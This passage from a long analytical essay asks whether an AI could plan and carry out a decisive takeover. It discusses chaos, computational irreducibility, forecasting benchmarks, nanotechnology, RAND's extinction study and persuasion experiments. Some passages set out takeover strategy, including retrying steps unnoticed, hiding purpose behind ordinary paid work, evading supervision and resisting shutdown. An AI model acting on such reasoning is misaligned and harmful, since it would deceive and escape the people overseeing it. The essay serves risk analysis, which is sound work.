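The reply about many AIs therefore defends two different scenarios. In the first, thousands of copies of one model act together. This is almost the same as the original scenario, with a group in place of the single AI, and Hanson can still ask how that model got far enough ahead of its rivals. In the second, different AIs form an alliance. This avoids Hanson's question, but it requires a conspiracy among systems that belong to competing companies or countries, and the argument for foom gives no reason to expect one. The conspiracy would also probably take longer than a secret, rapid advance inside one laboratory, and each member would have to predict, perhaps for years, what its partners and several governments were going to do.

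## Can any intelligence plan reliably in an unpredictable world?

Stories about a decisive strike often describe a long plan in which nothing goes wrong. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives an extreme example. You talk to an AI locked in a box, and something it says slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet. That sets off a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, ending with tiny factories that could kill everyone.

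Some critics reply that no amount of intelligence would make such planning possible. Small errors in a planner's knowledge can grow very quickly, some processes can't be predicted without working through every step, and the facts a planner would need are spread among millions of people. These objections cast doubt on the strike more than on the scenario's speed, since an AI doing research in a data centre can check its results as it goes. They apply equally to every AI, so they have no bearing on whether one AI gets ahead of the rest.

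### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, analysed this growth in a simplified game of pinball. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat board, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap *L* between any two is at least 5 centimetres.

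Imagine two balls that set off towards a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance *d* apart.

1. The disk is round, so the balls hit it at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference in angle is at least *d*/*R*.
2. Each ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived, which doubles the difference. The two paths now diverge by an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*.
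3. The balls travel at least *L* before they reach the next disk, and by then they are at least (2*L*/*R*) × *d* apart.

With these measurements, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After *N* bounces it is at least 5^*N* times its original size.

| Bounces | Uncertainty in the ball's position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm (the width of an atom) |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
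| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 12 | 2.4 cm |

After 12 bounces the uncertainty is larger than the radius of a disk. If one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it completely. Starting with less uncertainty than an atom's width would not help, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more precisely anyone fixes the ball's position, the less precisely they can fix its velocity.

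Better instruments extend the prediction surprisingly little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Placing it to within the width of an atom is a million times more precise, but it adds fewer than nine bounces, because the error grows about fivefold with each bounce and 5^9 is about two million. Heninger concludes that a superintelligence might be better than us at predicting the ball after eight bounces, but that nothing could predict it beyond twelve.

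### Skills with a low ceiling

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue more generally, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, that a superintelligence might be little better than people at a task either because the task is easy, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well. They call the second case a "low ceiling", and chaos theory makes it possible to prove that some tasks have one. Intelligence has diminishing returns on such tasks because exponentially better measurements extend a forecast by only a fixed amount of time.

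Heninger and Johnson accept that people fall far below the best possible performance on many other tasks. They also point out that the statistics of a chaotic system may be predictable even when its exact course is not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

Researchers at AI Impacts think chaos likely makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and the researchers report that uncertainty about their state typically multiplies in less than a second. So if an AI simulated someone's brain to test which words would persuade them, the simulation might stop matching the real person almost immediately.

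That is a good answer to the story about the tone of voice, which depends on one person's exact reaction, but it doesn't work well against ordinary persuasion. A fraudster has no model of his victims' neurons, but he knows what sort of message tends to work, and if he sends it to ten thousand people, he needs only a few to reply. The AI Impacts page itself suggests that rules of thumb may be the best way to predict people, and a superintelligence could have better rules of thumb than we do.

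### Wolfram's computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, gives a different reason to doubt that intelligence can foresee everything. He argues that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out how they end is to go through every step. Pollack, in *Stephen Wolfram On AI And Irreducible Complexity*, contrasts them with the motion of two bodies under gravity, where a formula turns the starting positions and speeds directly into a future position. An irreducible process has no such formula, so even someone who knew its starting state perfectly would have to follow it step by step. Chaos, by contrast, is a problem only when knowledge of the starting state is imperfect.

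Wolfram's favourite example is Rule 30, a recipe for colouring rows of squares black or white. The colour of each square depends on just three squares in the row above. The rule is easy to apply, but the pattern looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether there is a quick way to find the colour of the middle square in a distant row, so at that time the lack of a shortcut was unproved even for his best-known example.

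Mathematicians have proved that some processes are irreducible. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that some problems take a certain amount of computing time, which no method can reduce by much. Matthew Cook later proved that Rule 110, a close relative of Rule 30, can carry out any computation a computer can, so Turing's result also applies to Rule 110.

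Wolfram's broader claim, from *A New Kind of Science* (2002), is a conjecture that almost any process whose behaviour is not obviously simple can perform computations as sophisticated as any other process can. If so, the weather, economies and human brains are probably all irreducible, and a superintelligence would have no shortcut to predicting them. Nobody has proved that any of the three is irreducible. The theorems also rule out only a method that works in every case, so a method could still give the right answer in most of the cases a planner cares about. Wolfram himself says that irreducible systems contain "pockets" of reducibility, which is why science works.

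In November 2024, Wolfram and Yudkowsky argued about AI for more than four hours on Machine Learning Street Talk (*Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*). They spent much of that time on Yudkowsky's view that advanced AI could develop goals that conflict with human values. The blog New Savanna (2024) notes that Wolfram brought up irreducibility throughout, but that the two did not really engage with each other on AI risk until the fourth hour. Another listener, in *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, found the first hour incredibly frustrating because Wolfram kept going off on tangents.

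Wolfram had argued in a 2023 essay that irreducibility means we cannot always foresee what an AI will do if we let it use its full computing power, and that making it fully predictable would require giving up much of that power. This complicates the hope that irreducibility will protect us, because it would make the AI harder for its developers to predict as well as making the world harder for the AI to predict.

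An AI might also be able to simulate an irreducible process faster than it happens, even though it cannot skip steps. Suppose a government department takes six weeks to decide how to respond to a threat. An AI that could work through a rough version of the department's discussions in an hour would know the likely decision well before the officials did. It would not need to simulate every atom in the building, which it could not do anyway.

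### Hayek's dispersed knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is about central planning, but critics of the takeover scenario can use its argument too. Hayek was answering contemporaries who thought a planning office could run an economy as well as markets do. He argued that no single mind has all the relevant facts, though he agreed that if one did, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of calculation. One person knows of a ship about to sail half empty, and another knows of an idle machine. Facts like these change every day, and averaging them into statistics removes much of their value.

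Hayek thought prices solve this problem. If a major source of tin fails, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it. They do not need to know why tin has become scarce.

Economists have disagreed about whether computers change this. Oskar Lange, who had defended central planning in the 1930s, wrote in 1967 that an electronic computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second. In 1993 Allin Cottrell and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott argued that existing machines were fast enough to plan a national economy in detail. Among the critics of planning, Don Lavoie argued in 1985 that much economic knowledge is practical skill that people cannot write down, and that some of it comes into existence only because firms compete. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde argued in 2020 that machine learning and more computing power would not be enough either, because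 people have reasons to hide the truth from a planner and change their behaviour when the planner's policy changes.

Lavoie and Fernández-Villaverde have the stronger case, because fast calculation is no use without the right facts. An AI could collect far more facts than any Soviet ministry, especially if people used it all day at work and told it what they were doing. But they might be less candid if they suspected what it was for.

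However, an AI that wants to take over can begin by buying what it needs, without running the economy. Prices give it the benefit of other people's knowledge, as they do for Hayek's tin users, so it can order a part without knowing how the supplier makes it. Hayek's argument applies more strongly to what comes after the strike, because an AI that had killed everyone would have lost the people whose knowledge made the supply chains work.

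Prices also don't reflect many of the facts a secret operation depends on. The AI might need to know which laboratory technician opens parcels early or which guard takes an extra walk on Thursdays. Burglars need similar facts, and usually get them by watching the building first.

### Does AI's advantage shrink over longer horizons?

In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman made a related argument that relies less on any one theory, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but not to gain a similar advantage in long-term strategy. They argued that a sophisticated forecaster does much better than a simple one over short horizons, but both get worse as the horizon lengthens, until even the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. They thought an AI engineer would be very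 useful, but an AI chief executive might be hardly better than a human one.

They supported this with Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. The table shows how many standard deviations the average score in each occupation was above the average for all the men tested.

| Occupation | Test score above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
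| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Doctors scored higher than the heads of large companies but earned a third as much. Barak and Edelman argued that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers.

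Their theory fits the data less well than they suggest. The chief executives' scores rise steadily with company size, although running a larger company presumably involves longer plans and more people. AI Impacts offers another explanation for the gap between leaders and doctors, which is that companies may accept less intelligence in a leader in exchange for other qualities, such as charisma. An AI might not have to make that trade. AI Impacts also points out that finding the best rules of thumb for an unpredictable system can take a lot of skill.

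Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI trained with a reward only at the end of a long task will rarely reach a reward to learn from if each step carries some risk of a dead end. With a 1% risk per step, it gets through 100 steps 37% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only once in about 23,000 attempts. Their claim that reinforcement learning had so far achieved little outside games and other simple settings is no longer true, since companies now use it to train reasoning models. METR's latest results include models that can complete a working week's worth of software work, though a patient takeover would take years.

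Barak and Edelman's most useful point is that a hostile AI would face people equipped with AI systems of their own, built for limited tasks such as finding security flaws and checking software. If long-range planning gives the hostile AI only a small advantage, those systems might cancel it out. The AI Impacts page considers this unlikely, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. A reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay adds that an AI has to find only one long-term strategy that works, so showing that most would fail is not enough.

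### Control is often easier than prediction

Proponents' more direct reply to all these arguments is that someone who can intervene does not need to see far ahead. A pendulum balanced upside down will fall at the slightest disturbance, and nobody can tell in advance which way. But a motor that shakes its pivot up and down fast enough will keep it upright without any prediction.

The pinball calculation changes if the player can touch the ball. Suppose the player measures its position to within a tenth of a millimetre after each bounce and nudges it back on course. The error grows to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, when the player corrects it again. With the same instruments that allowed a forecast of three bounces, the player could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely.

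Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players try to keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board. They catch it on a flipper, aim for a ramp that scores well and sends the ball back to them, and repeat. They can therefore score well even though they can't forecast the ball's path beyond twelve bounces. Heninger wrote that you can't plan a consistently successful strategy without predictions, but the professionals' strategy works because it requires so few.

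A sensible AI would presumably choose its plans in the same way. It would prefer resources that are useful in almost any future, such as money, copies of itself and people's trust, and it would avoid plans that depend on one stranger's mood. It could also change course when something went wrong. The table shows the odds that a 20-step plan succeeds if each attempt at a step has a 90% chance of working and the AI can try each step up to three times. In the middle rows, a failed attempt may alert people, who then stop the plan.

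| Consequence of a failed attempt | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| The plan ends immediately | 12% |
| A 50% chance that people stop the plan | 34% |
| A 20% chance that people stop the plan | 64% |
| Nobody notices | 98% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the two sides can reach opposite conclusions about the same plan. It will seem hopeless to someone who imagines a script with no second chances, and nearly certain to succeed to someone who imagines a patient agent that can try again. The world is equally unpredictable in every row, and the result depends on whether people notice the failures and act on them.

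To control a system, an AI has to observe it continuously and be able to influence it. The AI Impacts page mentions cloud seeding, which gives people partial control over the weather, but says that controlling it would require adjusting the inputs every day. Constant adjustment is harder to hide than a single message. When the system includes people, each adjustment also gives them another chance to resist.

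But the defenders face the same limits. They cannot predict the AI's next move any better than it can predict theirs, and if events are chaotic, a government's plan for containing an AI may fail for reasons nobody could have foreseen. To take over, the AI only has to cope with uncertainty better than its opponents do. Chaos may reduce the AI's advantage, but there is no reason to think it would eliminate it.

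### The limit of weather forecasting

Weather is the best-studied chaotic system, and researchers have long thought that detailed forecasts become impossible after about two weeks. The estimate goes back to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Edward Lorenz gave the estimate a theoretical basis in 1969, arguing that errors spread quickly from small scales to large ones, an idea that became known as the butterfly effect. In a 2019 study, researchers calculated that even if forecasters measured the current weather ten times more accurately, useful forecasts for the middle latitudes would reach only about 15 days.

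Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, Google DeepMind's machine-learning weather model. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, an algorithm adjusted the recorded weather until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. The changes were about as large as typical measurement errors, and they reduced the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases fitted over a longer period, the forecasts were still useful after 27.5 days and detectably better than the unadjusted ones until day 33.

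However, the algorithm knew the outcome, like someone who watches a game of pinball and then works out where the ball must have started. Vonich and Hakim showed that starting conditions exist from which a model can follow the real weather for a month, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how to find those conditions in advance. Some of the changes to the starting conditions corrected GraphCast's own mistakes rather than errors in the measurements. When they gave the same starting conditions to a second model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Part of that difference arose because Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted data.

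Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. AI weather models do not show the butterfly effect at all. They can even be trained to run backwards and reconstruct the previous six and a half days of weather, which should be practically impossible in a physical simulation because small errors would grow too quickly. The researchers traced both results to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions of the air. When they ran the version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in one-hour steps instead of 24-hour steps, something like the butterfly effect appeared, and the length of a useful forecast fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

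GraphCast's lack of a butterfly effect is no evidence that the real atmosphere lacks one. Vonich and Hakim can reply that their forecasts matched the real weather, not just another simulation, and that the number of values the algorithm could adjust was only about 1.6% of the number it had to match. The true limit may well be longer than two weeks, but nobody has yet made a reliable 30-day forecast of weather that hadn't already happened.

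The history of AI weather models gives both sides reason for caution. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records, which was far more than a useful forecast required. AI models trained on about 40 years of records now forecast better than the best physical simulations, because they learn how small motions usually affect large ones without tracking each small motion. But their forecasts are good for days, not the months or years a long plan would need.

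### AI against expert forecasters

Political and economic events are closer to what a takeover would involve. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They thought much of the remaining error came from chance and the best forecasters were already close to the limit of what can be predicted. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes the prediction and calls it a great test case, because he generally disagrees with the two men but has never found a decisive refutation of this claim.

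ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. In April 2026 the superforecasters scored about 0.039 on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, and the best AI scored 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. A forecaster who always gave the correct answer a probability of about 80% would match the superforecasters' score, and one who always gave it about 76% would match the AI's.

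Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute had projected parity for November in an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

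In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result. The superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update, and the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment also suspected some AIs of copying market prices. When the researchers showed GPT-4.5 those prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

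The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but these are reasonable complaints. The point about copying also supports Hayek's argument, because a market price combines what many people know, and an AI that reads the price is using their knowledge.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which professionals and AIs answer the same new questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports how a team of the ten best AIs scored against a team of professionals in each season. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

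| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI. In a separate competition, the Summer Metaculus Cup, AIs held five of the top ten positions on 20 August, including first place. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete. He works with Preseen, a company that makes one of these AIs.

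Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far. The AIs have matched the best people but not clearly passed them, and the small improvement between spring and summer could be chance. It is too early to tell whether they have reached a ceiling or will pass the human level. Alexander expects a decisive answer within two years.

AIs already have a large advantage in speed and cost. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast of whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within five minutes the AI had consulted 212 sources and estimated the chance at 7%. A second AI's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. A planner that can get a new forecast every five minutes can compare hundreds of options and revise its plan whenever the news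 changes, even if each forecast is no better than a person's.

Forecasts that are easy to make become less valuable when opponents can make them too. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He doubted he could repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar AIs were now competing for the rest. AI Impacts calls markets "anti-inductive" because a pattern tends to disappear once people start to exploit it.

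None of these results covers a plan that lasts for years. The 297 questions in Metaculus's spring tournament were about events between January and May 2026. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but most of those settled so far are short-term. Nobody yet knows whether AI's forecasts hold up better or worse than people's over a period as long as the one in *AI 2027*. If AI's forecasts fail after a few months, an AI would have to keep correcting its plan, which would require reliable ways to act in the world as well as to observe it.

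## Could an AI carry out a decisive strike in the physical world?

An AI runs on chips in a data centre and has no body, however well it plans. To take control from people who resist, it would need a way to harm or threaten them, and afterwards a way to keep itself running. Critics who doubt that it would have either are disputing that an AI could carry out a decisive strike. Their objection does not affect how fast an AI could improve itself, and it applies equally to a single AI and a group.

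In September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic warned publicly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* described the routes people worry about, including biological and chemical weapons, a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure, and a dangerous concentration of power. According to the article, an AI would first have to get much better at making long plans on its own, hiding what it does, evading human supervision, breaking into systems that control physical equipment, and preventing people from switching it off. An AI could practise most of these skills inside a computer. Critics think it would be harder to get the other things a strike would need, such as materials, machines and workers.

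### Drexler's assemblers and Smalley's fingers

Critics call molecular nanotechnology magic more often than any other route to a decisive strike. Yudkowsky suggested it to Hanson in 2008, and in a later version he imagines machines about a thousandth of a millimetre across, made of something like diamond, that kill everyone on Earth in the same second. If such machines could copy themselves, the AI would need no factories, no workforce and hardly any time to prepare.

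The idea comes from K. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "molecular assemblers". Chemists normally mix substances and let the molecules collide at random. An assembler would hold reactive molecules in position to bond, building an object piece by piece. It could also build another assembler, so the number of assemblers could double repeatedly. Drexler expected a factory made of parts a million times smaller to produce a million times as much for its weight, because the parts can move a million times as often.

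Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought assemblers were physically impossible. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes a 2001 article in which Smalley wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". He argued that real fingers would be too fat, because controlling all the atoms in a reaction would take several fingers and there would be no room for them. They would also be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not come off.

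Drexler and Smalley debated molecular assemblers in four letters, published with an introduction by Baum (2003) in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

1. Drexler wrote that none of his designs had such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, position whole molecules without them, and an assembler could do the same.
2. Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and that biology cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. An assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries.
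3. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring the molecules together, and holding them in place would prevent most unwanted reactions.
4. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He expected the reactions that would work reliably to make "a very, very short list".

Smalley could not rule out every kind of self-copying molecular machine, because living cells are machines of that kind. But cells don't show that a dry, diamond-like version is possible, and Yudkowsky's scenario depends on machines much tougher than bacteria. The New Atlantis (2004), a journal about technology and society, judged that nobody had made a scientific case against Drexler's version that held up. That was fair about the claim of impossibility, but Smalley's last letter questioned how many of the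 reactions would actually work, which only experiments could settle.

### What researchers managed to build

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led the most serious attempt, the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s. The physicist Richard Jones criticised their approach in 2008, and they replied in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008) that he had listed "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Their timetable had nanofactories on sale by 2030.

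In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), the blogger titotal, the computational physicist who later criticised the *AI 2027* forecasts, looked into what had become of the project. Nearly all of the project's published work was theoretical. In one representative paper, the researchers simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. titotal compares the task to laying bricks when you can pick up a brick only by gluing it to your hand. You then have to glue the brick to the wall and pull your hand away without pulling the brick off too.

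In the simulation, the carbon pair bonded to the surface easily, but pulling the tool away took less energy if the carbon came with it. A tool tipped with germanium failed to leave the pair behind in four out of five attempts, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. Two tools would also tend to fuse if they met. The researchers later published a more advanced simulation in which the germanium tool worked every time, but titotal found that result hard to believe.

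Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had begun as a sceptic. It gave up on diamond after ten months because diamond surfaces are so hard to image at atomic scale that the team could not have told whether an atom had gone where it wanted. It then turned to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch, a real achievement but not a step towards an assembler. titotal could find hardly any mention of the diamond work after 2013, and guessed that at the current rate nanofactories like Drexler's were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

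Another forum post, *grey goo is unlikely*, gives physical reasons to doubt self-copying machines in general. For example, a machine made largely of a rare element would struggle to find enough of it to make copies, just as a shortage of iron often limits algae growth.

Readers who disagreed with titotal said that the pace of a small human project is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. The complaint is reasonable, and titotal had explicitly set aside the possibility of an intelligence explosion. But an AI would face the same chemistry. High-quality simulations can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer, and in a laboratory someone has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last attempt failed. One reader answered that a patient AI could wait weeks or months for a simulation. Another thought that highly engineered bacteria would be deadly enough without any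 diamond.

A patient AI has a better chance of success, but it is no longer the week-old system that Hanson ridiculed. An AI that relies on engineered organisms would use technology that already exists in part, but people have immune systems, medicines and quarantines to defend against it. To build diamond-like machines within weeks, an AI would have to complete nearly all of a research programme that had stalled at placing its first two atoms. Nobody has shown that to be impossible, but the theoretical studies do not show it to be likely. Yudkowsky says that nanotechnology is only an example, so its failure would not settle whether an AI could win.

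### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined less exotic weapons in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They tried to disprove it, considering only whether an AI could kill everyone and leaving aside whether it would want to.

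The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's conclusion on each of its three possible means of wiping out humanity.

| Means | Conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | Even all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would leave survivors |
| Engineered pathogens | Extinction not ruled out | Isolated communities would cut themselves off |
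| Deliberate heating of the climate | A true extinction threat | Large-scale chemical production, hidden from everyone for long enough |

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. The only scenario that might have refuted the hypothesis involved greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide. The amount required is less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, which is small for the world's chemical industry but very large for a secret project. The RAND team admitted it was unclear how AI would help bring this about.

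They concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. This makes the study less reassuring than the low odds of any single scenario suggest.

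Proponents objected that RAND had used the wrong standard, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population. An AI that had forced a surrender could take its time over anything else it wanted to do. The proponents are right about what a takeover requires, so RAND's finding on nuclear war is little reassurance, since a war that left survivors could still destroy every government. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, and an AI that could threaten people but had nobody to enforce its orders would be in a much weaker position.

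People also disagree about how much of an obstacle laboratory work would be. Safety assessments often assume that building weapons requires hands-on skill that can't be learned from text. In another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this assumption gives a false sense of security. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, answers in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion) that the same AIs could quickly develop vaccines, and that a hostile AI can wipe out humanity only if someone "magically gives it the capability to do so".

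Kaplan is right that the defenders would have AI too. But after designing a vaccine, they would have to test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people, and AI speeds up design far more than delivery. The defenders' main advantage is that they can work openly and in advance, for instance by watching for new outbreaks, as Vermeer recommends.

### Could an AI talk people into helping?

Persuasion is the requirement on RAND's list that researchers can test most directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The third repeated this with professional canvassers as the human persuaders. The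 table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

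The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, and still lost.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. In the last experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

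A field experiment published in November suggests that AI persuasion is hard to do in secret. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it for everyday tasks. With some participants, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points. On a broader three-question measure, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one.

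Part of the reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never heard its arguments. But even after adjusting for those people, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less keen to go on using it. The researchers had told it to be subtle, so a more aggressive chatbot might have persuaded more people, but more of them would have noticed the attempt.

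Both studies found that AI is very persuasive when it has someone's attention. The covert chatbot's results suggest that an AI would struggle to win over a whole country without being noticed. But an AI that needed help from a few particular people could talk to each of them openly for hours, as in the more successful experiments.

However, nobody in these experiments had to do anything dangerous or illegal. Participants risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and donors gave at most a pound. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Someone who agreed to help an AI carry out a strike might therefore change their mind within months unless the AI kept talking to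 them.

Recruiting people also creates witnesses. Suppose one person in a thousand would knowingly help an AI with something terrible, and one in a hundred of the others would report the request. If the AI asked ten thousand people, it would gain ten helpers and prompt about a hundred reports. The AI would do much better to hide its purpose and offer ordinary paid work, because a technician who thinks she is testing parts for a start-up has nothing to report.

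Adam Elkus, in The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, doubts that an AI could act smoothly through people. He compares the AI to Vladimir Putin, who badly misjudged whether Ukrainians would fight the 2022 invasion because his informants, spies and officers told him what he wanted to hear. An AI without a body would depend on people for every action, and they would cheat it as they cheat one another. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, have worked together to trick the companies' software into raising prices. Elkus argues that human greed and stupidity would hinder an AI as often as help it, but that stories about a takeover treat them only as something for the AI to exploit.

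He does not think this rules out a takeover. An AI could check the work by hiring two people for the same job and comparing their results, or by asking for photographs and measurements, although this would cost more and leave more traces. His argument is strongest against plans that need many strangers to do difficult things correctly the first time. It matters less if the AI can tolerate a lot of waste.

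### Who keeps the power on?

In Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says he thinks stories about AI give a lone genius the work of a large organisation. He compares them to the film *The Imitation Game*, in which Alan Turing and about half a dozen colleagues design, build and operate the machine that breaks the German Enigma code. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Hundreds more built the machines in several factories, and by the end of the war hundreds of women were operating dozens of them. Turing's ideas were essential, but they would have achieved little without this labour.

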